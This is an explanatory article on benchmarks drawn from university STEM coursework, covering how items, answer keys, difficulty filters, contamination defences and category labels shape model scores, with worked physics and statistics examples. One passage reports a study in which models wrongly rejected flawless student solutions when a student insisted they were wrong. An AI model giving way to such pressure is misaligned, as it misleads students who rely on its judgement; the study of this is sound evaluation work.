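# Testing language models on university STEM coursework: how benchmark design reveals or hides weaknesses

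## What a coursework benchmark contains and what its score means

A language model is a computer program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions, and many of them accept images as well as words. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the principle as giving a model extra computing time to "think" first. Developers teach this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through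 such training, with striking results in fields where answers are easy to verify.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a benchmark as a standardised, often numerical test used to compare AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A coursework benchmark takes its tasks from university homework, exams, textbooks or syllabuses, mostly in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

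Course problems are practical to use in a benchmark. Instructors have many scripts to mark, so they tend to set questions with definite answers, which a computer can often mark too. The level is clear from the course, and there is usually a full written solution to mark answers against. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Classroom Final Exam* that years of use in class tend to remove the mistakes and ambiguities still found in newly written questions.

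### One problem and its parts

Their benchmark, CFE-Bench, holds 449 problems from real courses, with solutions by the instructors. In one of them a heavy block of mass $M$ slides at speed $v_0$ towards a puck of much smaller mass $m$, which sits at rest at a distance $L$ from a wall. All collisions are elastic, meaning that they lose no kinetic energy. The puck rattles back and forth between the wall and the oncoming block, and each hit slows the block a little more until it turns round. How close to the wall does the block get? The answer is

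$$x_{\min} = L\sqrt{\frac{m}{M}}.$$

For a 100 kg block, a 1 kg puck and a distance of 2 m, that comes to 20 cm. The result does not depend on the speed $v_0$, so a faster block gets exactly as close as a slower one.

In a benchmark, this problem becomes an item, which is the question together with everything attached to it. The item is in the physics category and in the text-only part of the collection, since a solver needs no figure. Its reference solution is the instructor's worked solution, which people take as correct. That solution may run to a page, most of which is no use for marking, so Gao and colleagues had experts write a final-answer summary as well. The summary for this item has one entry, a variable named $x$ of the type "formula", described as the minimum distance between the block and the wall. The answer key is the value that belongs in that entry, $L\sqrt{m/M}$. Other items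 have several entries.

The block and the puck also illustrate a drawback of course material. Harvard University's *Block and bouncing ball* (2003), a solution sheet for a weekly problem, works through a very similar set-up and is much older than any chat assistant. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if its problems or their solutions were in a model's training data. A model trained on the sheet may recall the formula rather than derive it, and a grader can't tell which happened from the formula alone.

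### From marks to a score

The solver is the model that has to solve the problem. The grader is the program or model that compares the solver's answer with the answer key. In the simplest scheme the grader gives item $i$ a mark $s_i$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and the accuracy over $N$ items is the average mark:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, used this definition on 1,203 problems from *Fundamentals of Physics*, the widely used textbook by Halliday and Resnick. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini solved the problems, and GPT-5 graded the answers. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, they ran every problem five times and averaged the 6,015 marks. They checked 600 of the marks themselves and found 14 wrong. They did not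 check the answer key and assumed that the textbook contained no errors.

An average over repeated runs doesn't show whether a model fails the same problems each time. A model with 90% accuracy may solve nine problems in ten every time and the tenth never, or it may solve every problem nine times out of ten. To tell these cases apart, a report can also give the share of problems that the model solves at least once. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives both numbers for a sample from UGPhysics, a benchmark of undergraduate physics. On the 82 problems left after faulty ones were removed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 92.07% over four attempts and solved 93.90% at least once. The grader rejected 26 of 328 attempts, and 20 of those 26 were on five problems that the model missed all four times. Most of the failures therefore reflect something about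 those five problems, or about how they were marked, rather than random slips.

Like a grader, a checker judges solutions. Researchers use a grader to measure a solver, but when they test a checker, they are measuring how well the model judges. They give it a solution that it did not write, and the benchmark scores its verdict.

### The answer, the reasoning and the error nobody noticed

Accuracy measures whether a model's final answers are correct. Anyone relying on a model for coursework also wants to know whether its reasoning is sound and whether it would notice a mistake, its own or a student's. A single score doesn't separate these abilities, and an example from *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much it can leave out.

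The problem is to find the ratio of the energy that a perfectly black body at 298 K, about room temperature, emits at 450 nm (blue) to the energy it emits at 700 nm (red). The correct ratio is $2.10\times10^{-16}$. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 wrote the correct formula but made an arithmetic error and got $4.39\times10^{-16}$. When told to have a Python program do the arithmetic, it put a wavelength on the wrong side of the fraction and got $3.95\times10^{33}$. Both answers score zero, although the first attempt went wrong only in the arithmetic and the second got the physics wrong. GPT-4 also gave the second answer even though it is clearly absurd, since it implies that objects at room temperature glow overwhelmingly blue.

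The opposite mismatch is a correct answer without correct reasoning. The block-and-puck problem requires the solver to find the distance "by explicitly analyzing each collision", but the answer key contains only the formula. A solver that remembers the formula, or guesses that $L$ must shrink by some simple power of $m/M$ and picks the right one, gets full marks. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) point out in *EngTrace* that both kinds of mismatch also occur in engineering problems.

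A model's ability to notice errors needs a separate test. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) includes one, built from 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that engineering students meet in their first mechanics course. Thirteen models attempted the problems and scored between 64.5% and 97.0%. They also checked program-generated student solutions, some with one planted error such as a reversed sign. When a solution was flawed, the model had to declare it wrong and name the first faulty step. Every model did well at this, scoring between 90.4% and 100%.

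Apostolakis and colleagues also showed each model a flawless solution with a message from a student who insisted that it was wrong and demanded to know where the mistake was. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the flawless solution in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases. A high rate of catching errors therefore does not show that a model is a good checker, because a model that finds fault with everything would also have a high rate. It is less clear how much the student's insistence contributed, because the researchers did not test the same solutions with a neutral question. Without that comparison, the results cannot distinguish models that gave way under pressure from models that distrust students' work.

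### From SciBench to 2026

Early tests of language models' mathematical and scientific problem-solving were mostly at school level. By 2023 these revealed little about the best models; GPT-4 had scored 163 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the GRE, the American admission test for graduate study. In response, Wang and colleagues built SciBench. They chose 789 problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics that need calculus, differential equations or serious numerical work, and asked for a number instead of offering a choice of answers. The best combination of model and prompt averaged 43.22%. On a closed set of 103 university exam problems, which were less likely to be in training data, the best average was higher, at 51.57%. This is only mildly reassuring about contamination, because the subjects of the two sets matched only in part. The exams included differential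 equations, which one of the textbooks covers, but also data mining and machine learning, and none of the ten textbooks is devoted to either.

*Capabilities of Large Language Models in Control Engineering* (Kevian, Syed and colleagues, 2024) introduced ControlBench, a set of 147 undergraduate problems on control, the theory of keeping a system such as a car's cruise control steady. Each problem has a worked solution. Human experts marked the answers, so they could assess the reasoning as well as the final numbers. One problem asks for the two settings of a cruise controller that recovers from a change of slope within about ten seconds, and many pairs of settings would work. The reference solution gives 48.94 and 11.76. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, proposed 48.1 and 10.4 after sound reasoning and a calculation slip that the experts considered minor. Comparing the numbers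 with an answer key would have shown only that they differed.

Claude 3 Opus solved 58.5% of ControlBench, GPT-4 45.6% and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra 34.0%. If the benchmark's 147 problems are a random sample of all such problems, the standard error of a score $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/147}$, or about 4 percentage points here, so another sample could easily have put Claude 3 Opus anywhere between 50% and 67%. For each wrong answer, Kevian and colleagues then told the model to check its work and fix the errors. Claude 3 Opus corrected 15 of its 61 wrong answers, Gemini 7 of 97 and GPT-4 3 of 80. They did not give this instruction after right answers, so the experiment did not measure how many of those the models would have changed to wrong ones.

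*EEE-Bench* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, November 2024) contains 2,860 problems from electrical and electronics engineering, all with images such as circuit diagrams. Nearly three quarters are multiple-choice. GPT-4o had the highest score, 46.78%, compared with 17.45% for random guessing.

That same autumn, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, tested ChatGPT on about 115 pieces of work covering a whole control course at the University of Illinois. It earned 82.24% against a class average of 84.99%. This score is not comparable with GPT-4's 45.6% on ControlBench, because ChatGPT also received lecture notes and could retry homework questions after being told an answer was wrong. ChatGPT nearly matched the class on homework and beat it on exams, 89.72% to 84.81%, but it scored only 64.34% on programming projects, where the students averaged 80.99%. Coursework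 benchmarks collect homework and exam questions but mostly leave out open-ended projects, which have no short answer to put in a key.

Since then some of these sets have come close to saturation, where the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Problems from *Fundamentals of Physics* allow a rough comparison over time. GPT-4-Turbo solved about 25% of those that Wang and colleagues selected. In July 2026 Bralin and Rebello reported that o4-mini, by then no longer a leading model, scored about 90%, with 96% on text-only problems and 79% on those with images. The two selections of problems differ, but hardly enough to explain the jump. The best model reached 97.0% on the truss problems, and the strongest models in EngTrace also score near the maximum.

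In September 2026, three leading models scored between 78% and 87% on a sample of 100 UGPhysics problems. Physicists working with Ansari then examined the 22 problems that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every time in a separate run. They attributed one of these failures to the model. Eighteen problems had a defective question or reference solution, and in the other three the grader had rejected a correct answer. After the repairs, the three models scored between 88% and 92%. This procedure favours the models, because the physicists checked only failures and would have missed any faulty answer key that matched a wrong answer. Even so, the models have little room left to improve on this benchmark.

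Models still score well below 100% on other course-level benchmarks. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), they scored from 54.8% (Gemini 2.0) to 78.1% (Grok 4.3) on three multiple-choice statistics exams, one of them at graduate level. Newer generations mostly beat older ones, so the lowest scores partly reflect the age of the models. On CFE-Bench, the best score in February 2026 was 59.69%, by a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.50% on Ansari and colleagues' UGPhysics sample before any repairs. Unlike that sample, CFE-Bench includes problems with images, and it gives no credit unless every value in the final-answer summary is right. Its problems may also be harder. The two scores alone are not enough to determine how much each factor contributes to the gap.

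## Where the problems come from and how they are sorted

Benchmark developers usually collect far more problems than they publish. *R-Bench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started with 10,270 questions from the exams, textbooks, quizzes and homework of more than 100 courses at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and kept 1,759, about one in six. A model's score reflects only the questions that were kept, and different selection rules would have produced a different score. Differences in selection may also explain some of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on CFE-Bench and UGPhysics.

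### What each source favours

Gao and colleagues built CFE-Bench from exams, quizzes and homework that instructors had posted on course web pages. Six instructors gave explicit permission and checked the problems and solutions from their own courses. This source probably favours subjects whose teachers post worked solutions and whose problems end in a number or a formula. Physics supplies 173 of the 449 items and mathematics 110, while computer science has 12 in the text-only part. The overall score therefore mostly reflects performance in physics and mathematics, although the benchmark covers more than 20 subjects.

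For *U-MATH*, Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024) worked with Gradarius, a company that supplies mathematics teaching software to American universities. They chose 1,100 problems from tens of thousands of previously unpublished ones in current courses. These cover algebra, precalculus, sequences and series, and three branches of calculus. One problem gives the position of a particle on a line as $s(t)=2t^3-3t^2-12t+8$ and asks when the particle speeds up. This happens when its velocity, $6t^2-6t-12$, and its acceleration, $12t-6$, have the same sign, which is between $t=-1$ and $t=\tfrac12$ and after $t=2$. The reference solution starts the first interval at 0 because time cannot be negative here, and the problem's author notes that students often overlook this restriction.

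A platform that serves many large classes is a good source of such common traps, but its problems come mostly from the early part of a degree. U-MATH has no section on linear algebra or differential equations. *CUMath* (Tran and Charoenphon, 2025) includes both subjects among its 2,100 problems from undergraduate courses.

SciBench's problems come from textbooks, as do Bralin and Rebello's physics problems. Textbooks cover a course evenly and often print the answers. But an end-of-chapter exercise usually calls for that chapter's method, and after decades in print, its solution is probably online in many places. TrussTutor-Bench includes both textbook and original problems, so the two can be compared directly.

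The problems in *HARDMath2*, by Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, come from a graduate course in applied mathematics at Harvard. Each student had to design at least one problem a week that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could not solve. The 211 problems, some of them adapted from textbooks, mostly concern equations and integrals for which a solver must find a good approximate formula. Students tested their drafts on the model by clicking a button in a shared spreadsheet, then revised them based on the verdict it returned.

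The students writing the problems soon learned how to confuse models. One way was to take an equation and add a complicated term that equals zero for the correct solution. The solution stays the same, but models that could often solve the plain equation looked for a new one and got it wrong. These problems are still correct applied mathematics, and their solutions were checked numerically and reviewed by other students. But the set favours problems that confuse models, which may not be the ones students find hard.

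In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,500 new multiple-choice questions for the kind of master's courses they teach, in linear algebra, optimisation, vector calculus, probability and scientific programming in Python. Each question has three options, and the wrong ones reflect common student errors. One question requires the singular values of a matrix $A$, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $A^\top A$, and one of the wrong options leaves out the square root.

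The format favours points that a question can settle in a line or two, and it rewards guessing. If a model either knows the answer or picks one of the three options at random, a score of $p$ means that it knows a share

$$k = \frac{p-\frac13}{1-\frac13}$$

of the answers. The eight models that Raimondi and colleagues tested scored from 70.4% to 90.9%, which corresponds to about 56% and 86% by this formula. The weakest model thus looks much closer to the strongest than it is.

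### What the filters remove

Most teams discard problems that a computer can't mark. Guo and colleagues left out proofs, and Gao and colleagues left out open-ended problems and those that need a physical experiment. Proofs make up much of a mathematics degree and laboratory work much of a physics degree, so these benchmarks cover only part of either degree. Gao and colleagues also dropped yes/no and multiple-choice questions, which a model could often get right by guessing.

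U-MATH went through a longer series of filters. Chernyshev and colleagues first dropped problems that were multiple-choice, had solutions of fewer than 100 characters, were marked as needing a calculator, or had more than one image. They then had five small language models attempt the rest and kept the 150 with the lowest average success rate in each subject. Mathematicians and the platform's content team checked these for faulty questions and wrong answer keys. Finally, calculus teachers at the Stevens Institute of Technology judged whether the problems suited university students, and rated 4.3% of them as high-school level.

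Chernyshev and colleagues adopted the calculator rule because they wanted to measure reasoning and regarded arithmetic as a known weakness of language models. The rule would probably have excluded SciBench's black-body problem. A model can therefore score high on U-MATH despite poor arithmetic. That weakness matters little to a student of pure calculus but a good deal to one with an engineering assignment full of decimals.

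Choosing the problems that models fail has less obvious effects. Suppose that models A and B each solve 700 of 1,000 problems, and that 600 of these are the same. A benchmark maker who uses A as the filter keeps the 300 problems that A failed. B solves 100 of those, so it scores 33%, and A scores zero. The two models are equally good, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of filter. In general, B's expected accuracy on the filtered set is

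$$P(\text{B correct}\mid \text{A wrong}) = \frac{P(\text{B correct and A wrong})}{P(\text{A wrong})},$$

which depends on how far the two models fail on the same problems as well as on how good B is.

HARDMath2 comes close to this extreme case. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model the students had to defeat, scored 8.5%. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57.7%, which Roggeveen and colleagues call a marked improvement in the Gemini family. The later model is surely better, but the size of the jump is weak evidence of how much better, because the students had chosen problems that the earlier one would fail. Other models' scores are more informative. GPT-4o, which was not the students' official target, scored only 4.2%, and DeepSeek V3 scored 18.9%, so the students had evidently found weaknesses that many models of that generation shared.

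This effect should be weaker in U-MATH, because its filter averages over five models from different developers. One of them, Llama-3.1 8B, later scored 33.7% on the text-only problems. Ministral 8B, a model of similar size that was not used in the filter, scored 26.9%, so being part of the filter did not obviously lower Llama's score. Some subjects remained easier than others after filtering. Llama-3.1 8B solved 60.0% of the text-only algebra problems but only 22.7% of those in integral calculus. The filter kept the 150 hardest problems in each subject, and these are still fairly easy if the subject's original pool was easy.

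Researchers can measure how much a filtered question set depends on the model used to filter it. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark in which models look up facts and calculate with them, researchers repeated the difficulty filter with a second, weaker model. Of the questions that had passed the first time, 78.8% passed again. About a fifth therefore counted as difficult for the first model but not for the second.

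Guo and colleagues selected questions by the length of a model's reasoning, not by whether the model failed them. They gave each question to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and dropped those on which it used fewer than 2,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A question could stay even if o1 got it right, and o1 later scored 69.0% on the text questions. But reasoning length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a model may also write at length because a calculation is tedious or a question is badly worded.

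Any difficulty filter based on failure also tends to keep items with wrong answer keys. No solver can get credit for a correct answer to such an item, so it looks extremely hard. If 20 of 2,000 calculus problems (1%) have a wrong key, a filter that keeps the 150 problems with the lowest success rates will keep nearly all of the 20, and the share of faulty items will rise to about 13%. Human checks are therefore most useful after such a filter, which is where Chernyshev and colleagues put theirs. *SABRE* (2026), which describes an automated way of building image questions, requires a person to verify every item that the filter model failed, because failure is evidence of difficulty but not of validity.

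Raimondi and colleagues used the models' failures to find bad questions rather than hard ones. For each question, they computed the share of eight models that answered wrongly and the share of those models that chose the same wrong option. If six of the eight models are wrong and five of those six choose the same option, the two figures are 75% and 83%. Such agreement may mean that the option marked wrong is very tempting, or that it is correct. They reviewed the suspicious questions by hand and corrected or removed those with errors or unclear wording.

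This procedure can't find an error in the answer key if most of the models chose the same wrong answer. The published scores come from the same eight models, and correcting questions they were marked wrong on will mostly raise those scores. CompMath-MCQ may therefore look slightly easier for these eight than for an equally good model that wasn't used in the check.

For problems with images, a benchmark maker has to check whether the image is needed. Gao and colleagues discarded any image item that was solvable from the text alone, and any for which a model could answer every step of the solution without seeing the picture. U-MATH had no such rule, and two OpenAI models that received only the text still solved many of its 200 visual problems. o3-mini solved 34.5% and o1-mini solved 46.5%, compared with 58.5% for the best models that saw the images. Chernyshev and colleagues attribute such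 successes to guesses, unnecessary images and errors by the grader.

Removing these items makes the score a better test of reading diagrams, but it probably also removes many of the easiest items, which makes the remaining set harder for reasons unrelated to vision. The filter may also become less effective as models improve. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered multiple-choice law questions until Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than chance when it saw the answer options without the question. GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of them correctly in the same condition. That figure does not carry over directly to CFE-Bench, whose items lack the clues that answer options give, but an item labelled "unsolvable without the image" has likewise been shown to be unsolvable only for the models and people who tried it.

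### Contamination and the defences against it

The instructors behind CFE-Bench posted their problems openly on course pages, where programs that gather training text can collect them. Raimondi and colleagues grade benchmarks by this risk of contamination: high when the problems come from public textbooks, websites or forums; medium when they come from recent competitions whose sources are partly public; low when they have not been online; and absent when they are new. They rate U-MATH as low risk and their own benchmark as free of risk. CFE-Bench would rank as high risk by the same definitions.

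These grades hold only for the day of release. Chernyshev and colleagues published U-MATH with its answers in 2024, and Raimondi and colleagues put their questions on a public website. Developers may have since trained models on both sets, by accident or on purpose. A score from before a set was published is therefore better protected against this than a later score on the same problems.

A private set, such as SciBench's closed set of exam problems, stays uncontaminated for longer. But outsiders can't check its answer key for mistakes, and the defects that physicists found in UGPhysics suggest that this can be a serious drawback. Privacy is also incomplete, because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the questions to the company that runs it.

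Writing new questions protects against a model recalling a particular item, but the model may still know the content. The fact about singular values is in almost every linear algebra textbook. A model that learned it there has done what a student is supposed to do, so its correct answer is not a sign of contamination. Whether a question is new may matter little for short conceptual questions, but it matters more for long problems, because a model that has seen the solution can skip the work the problem was meant to test.

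Researchers can also look for contamination by changing the items. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew its engineering problems partly from public benchmarks and used a language model to change their wording, numbers or both, and humans checked the results. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the altered versions. On problems that take several steps, accuracy fell by 11.4% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

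Zhou and colleagues interpret the larger drops as a sign that some models rely on surface patterns. But they asked the rewriting model to make the answer "as difficult as possible" while keeping it correct, so the altered problems may simply have been harder, which would lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's. The small drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash is also ambiguous. The model may never have seen the originals, or it may have seen them and been able to solve the new versions anyway. Programs that generate many versions of a problem from one template allow a cleaner comparison.

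### Sorting by subject, level and kind of thinking

A total score does not show which problems a model failed, so benchmark makers sort them into categories and report a score for each. These scores are only as reliable as the category labels, and labeling methods vary widely.

Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, fixed the categories before any questions existed. They divided nine fields, from civil engineering to fire science, into 55 subdomains. They combined each subdomain with seven types of question (definition, explanation, calculation, comparison, design, troubleshooting and code) and three levels (undergraduate, graduate and professional). This gives

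$$55\times 7\times 3 = 1{,}155$$

cells. For each cell, GPT-5 Mini received the labels and wrote 50 questions with answers, which makes 57,750 items in all. The even numbers are an advantage, because no popular topic can dominate the total.

The labels record what GPT-5 Mini was asked to produce, which may differ from what it produced. Another model rated the quality of a tenth of the items, but a quality rating does not establish that a "graduate" question is at graduate level. The results give some reason to doubt the levels. The tested models did best on undergraduate questions, worse on professional ones and worst on graduate ones, so the professional questions were not the hardest for them. The labels could still be correct, since professional questions may require judgement about safety and cost while graduate ones require harder mathematics, but the level is not a simple measure of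 difficulty.

The "code" category has a more basic problem, which is that its meaning shifts. Naser and colleagues first define it as guidance on codes and standards, such as the rules that a building must satisfy, but their difficulty scheme treats it as computer programming, with requirements for tests and the handling of unusual inputs. They attribute small models' weak results in this category to a lack of engineering-related program code in the training data. Readers can't tell which ability the score measures without reading the items.

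EngiBench has three levels, which Zhou and colleagues illustrate with drones. A Level 1 problem requires one formula. For example, a drone that draws 200 W for 30 minutes uses $200\times1800 = 360{,}000$ joules. A Level 2 problem takes several steps, such as working out whether a drone with an 8,000 mAh, 11.1 V battery has enough energy to fly 6 km at 30 km/h, if it draws 180 W on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half. Each half takes a tenth of an hour, so the flight uses $21.6+18 = 39.6$ watt-hours, and the battery holds $8\times11.1 = 88.8$, which is enough. Level 3 asks for the design of an urban delivery drone, with a justified balance between range, load and cost. There is no single correct answer, and graders mark the solution against a list of criteria.

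For the first two levels, a language model decided whether each problem belonged to engineering, then assigned its discipline and level, and people checked the results. The levels are separated by the number of steps, which is fairly easy to apply but doesn't indicate the stage of education. The sources include GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, so some Level 1 or Level 2 items may come from well below university, and how many do matters to anyone interested in coursework.

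People can agree more easily on whether a problem needs one step or several than on what kind of thinking it requires. *STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to sort 20,374 problems from existing benchmarks by both subject and kind of thinking. It places each problem in a grid of 27 branches of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology by the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research that runs from remembering a fact, through applying and analysing, to creating something new. The grid is meant to separate a model's lack of knowledge in one branch from a general difficulty with demanding kinds of thought.

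GPT-4o assigned both labels. Master's and doctoral students with suitable backgrounds then reviewed the labels on a tenth of the problems, with agreement scores between 0.87 and 0.92. Because the students were judging existing labels, they may have accepted some that they would not have chosen themselves.

Even a modest error rate blurs the picture. Suppose that a model solves 80% of the problems in one category and 40% in another of equal size, and that a tenth of the labels in each should be the other one. The reported scores become

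$$0.9\times80+0.1\times40 = 76\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9\times40+0.1\times80 = 44\%,$$

and a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 32.

Labelling problems by the kind of thinking they require is difficult because that depends on the solver as well as on the problem. The block-and-puck problem, for instance, may require analysis from one solver and only memory from another. A label describes the approach the labeller had in mind. Some of the subject labels are also surprising, since the physics part of STEMVerse includes PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical common sense. STEMVerse's findings about the causes of failure should be read with these limits in mind.

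### How much a small category can bear

Sorting problems into narrow categories leaves few in each. U-MATH has 200 problems with images, but only four are about sequences and series. Several models solved three of the four, for a score of 75%. The standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty for such a score, is unreliable with so few problems. For a score of 75%, it gives a 95% range of 33% to 117%, and for a model that solved all four, it gives an uncertainty of zero.

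The Wilson interval is more suitable for small numbers. For a share $\hat p$ of correct answers among $n$ problems, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for a confidence level of 95%. The interval contains the values of the true success rate that are reasonably compatible with the observed result. With $\hat p = 0.75$ and $n = 4$, the term $z^2/n$ is 0.960 and the square root is 0.327. The ends are therefore

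$$\frac{0.75+0.480\pm1.96\times0.327}{1.960},$$

or about 30% and 95%. A model with this score might fail most problems of the kind or almost none.

A score is a much more precise estimate of a model's ability in a category with more problems. The table gives the interval for a model that solves three quarters of the problems.

| Problems in the category | Example of a category of this size | 95% Wilson interval for a score of 75% |
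|---|---|---|
| 4 | U-MATH, sequences and series with images | 30% to 95% |
| 12 | CFE-Bench, computer science without images | 47% to 91% |
| 28 | U-MATH, multivariable calculus with images | 57% to 87% |
| 200 | U-MATH, all problems with images | 69% to 80% |
| 900 | U-MATH, all text-only problems | 72% to 78% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 25% on the four visual problems in this category, although it shared first place across all 200 visual problems. Its interval runs from about 5% to 70% and overlaps widely with that of the models that scored 75%, some of which, including o3-mini, had not received the images. Four problems are too few to rank the models, and Chernyshev and colleagues mark categories with fewer than 30 problems as small. The text-only problems on the same topic give a much narrower interval. OpenAI's o1 solved 140 of 150, or 93.3%, with an interval from 88% to 96%.

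HARDMath2 has a similar weakness. On asymptotic series, which approximate a quantity by successive terms, o3 scored 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 25% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking 20%, while most of the other models scored zero. These round fractions suggest that the category contains only a handful of problems, so the difference between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may reflect a single problem. Roggeveen and colleagues also left out answers that their grading program could not read, so the number of problems behind each percentage may differ between models.

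Running each problem several times does not solve this. Five attempts at each of four problems give 20 marks, which measure the model's performance on those four problems more precisely but add no new problems to the sample. The interval also assumes that the problems are a random sample of some larger group. After the filters described above, that group is something like "problems on series that small models tend to fail", rather than "university problems on series".

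The finest grids are the most vulnerable to chance. Naser and colleagues tested their models on a tenth of ERI, which leaves about five items in each of the 1,155 cells, and they sensibly report results for whole fields, question types and levels. STEMVerse has 162 cells with an average of 126 problems each, but the average in biology is only 34, and the problems are concentrated in the levels for applying and analysing. Even if every cell were large, about 8 of the 162 would have a 95% confidence interval that missed the true value by chance. The cell where a model scores lowest is likely to be one where chance also lowered its score.

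## Reference solutions and how they are verified

Every score depends on the answer keys being right, however carefully a benchmark maker sorts the items. A grader can mark the block-and-puck problem using only the formula $L\sqrt{m/M}$, but checking that the formula is correct requires the reference solution, which also gives the assumptions, method, units and intermediate results.

### The block and the puck, worked in full

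The problem specifies that all collisions are elastic and that the puck is much lighter than the block, but not that the floor is frictionless or the wall fixed. An instructor can leave out these assumptions because physics students take them for granted, and with friction the problem would have no definite answer.

The solution uses a fact from the same course: after an elastic collision, two bodies move apart as fast as they came together. Suppose that the block and the puck collide at a distance $d$ from the wall, with a closing speed $w$. Afterwards the puck runs ahead towards the wall at speed $u$ and the block follows at speed $V$, so $u-V=w$. The puck bounces off the wall without losing speed and meets the block again after a time $t$, at a distance $d'$ from the wall. In that time the block covers $d-d'$ and the puck covers $d+d'$:

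$$d-d' = Vt, \qquad d+d' = ut.$$

Subtracting the left equation from the right one gives $2d'=(u-V)t=wt$. Adding them gives $2d=(u+V)t$. Since the block and the puck are now moving towards each other, $u+V$ is the new closing speed $w'$. Dividing one result by the other gives

$$\frac{d'}{d}=\frac{w}{w'}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w'd'=wd.$$

Closing speed times distance from the wall is therefore the same at every collision. At the first collision, the puck is at rest a distance $L$ from the wall, so the product is $v_0L$.

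The second collision is easy to check. The heavy block hardly slows down at first, so $V\approx v_0$ and $u\approx 2v_0$. The block covers $2L/3$ while the puck, moving twice as fast, covers $4L/3$, so they meet again at $L/3$. Their closing speed is $3v_0$, and multiplying it by the distance gives $3v_0\times L/3=v_0L$.

At the turning point the block is at rest and the puck has all the energy:

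$$\tfrac12 mu^2=\tfrac12 Mv_0^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u=v_0\sqrt{\frac{M}{m}}.$$

This is also the closing speed, since only the puck is moving. Dividing $v_0L$ by it gives $x_{\min}=L\sqrt{m/M}$. If the puck has a ten-thousandth of the block's mass and starts 1 m from the wall, it reaches 100 times the block's initial speed, and the block gets within 1 cm of the wall.

The formula is an approximation, because the block's speed changes in jumps and usually skips zero. With a mass ratio of 10,000, the error is below 0.01%. But if the block is only three times as heavy as the puck, it turns round at $0.50L$, while the formula gives $0.58L$. The answer therefore depends on the puck being much lighter than the block, a condition that is easy to overlook in the problem statement.

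Checking units is a weaker test. The ratio $m/M$ has no units, so the answer is a length, as it should be. This check would catch a stray $v_0$ in the formula, but it would miss the wrong answer $Lm/M$, which is also a length.

Gao and colleagues found that models' solutions to CFE-Bench problems typically have more steps than the instructors' solutions, which they interpret as inefficiency. But some of the extra steps may be ones that the instructor skipped because the students knew them. For example, an instructor could write the solution to a collision problem in three or four lines for a class that has just studied collisions.

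### How answer keys go wrong

Years of use may remove the mistakes from a course problem, but students solve it with a textbook and an instructor to consult, and a benchmark copy lacks that context. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) lists several examples from SciBench. In one, the solver must include air resistance "in the previous problem" but isn't given that problem's data. In another, the units of a force constant are unclear, and the answer is either 27 or 113 kJ/mol depending on how the solver reads them.

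Some answer keys are wrong. In another SciBench item, two events have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the probability that at least one occurs is 0.9. The probability that both occur is $0.8+0.5-0.9=0.4$. The key gives 0.9, which is impossible because the probability that both occur cannot exceed 0.5, the probability of the less likely event.

Unstated assumptions are harder to judge, because every problem has some. Ansari and colleagues count a missing assumption as a fault only if a solver needs it to find the intended answer and cannot infer it unambiguously from the problem. This rule counts the missing air-resistance data as a fault, but not the frictionless floor.

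Scanning a book also introduces errors. Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026) collected problems for *TPS-CalcBench* from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flow. The scanning software sometimes read β as 3 and extracted the numbers in "Eq. (6-85)" as two given quantities, 6 and 85. It also treated graph axis labels as data.

Zheng and colleagues set three conditions for keeping an item. It must be self-contained, so that a solver needs no figure, table or earlier example missing from the text. It must be verifiable, with a single numerical answer that an expert has confirmed. It must also be reliably scorable, so that the grader can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

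| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Automatic extraction from the textbook | 4,560 |
| Merging duplicates and repairing misread text | about 2,200 |
| Removing passages that are not problems, adding a few missed ones | 2,250 |
| Automatic check that answers can be scored | 1,930 |
| Expert review | 1,160 |
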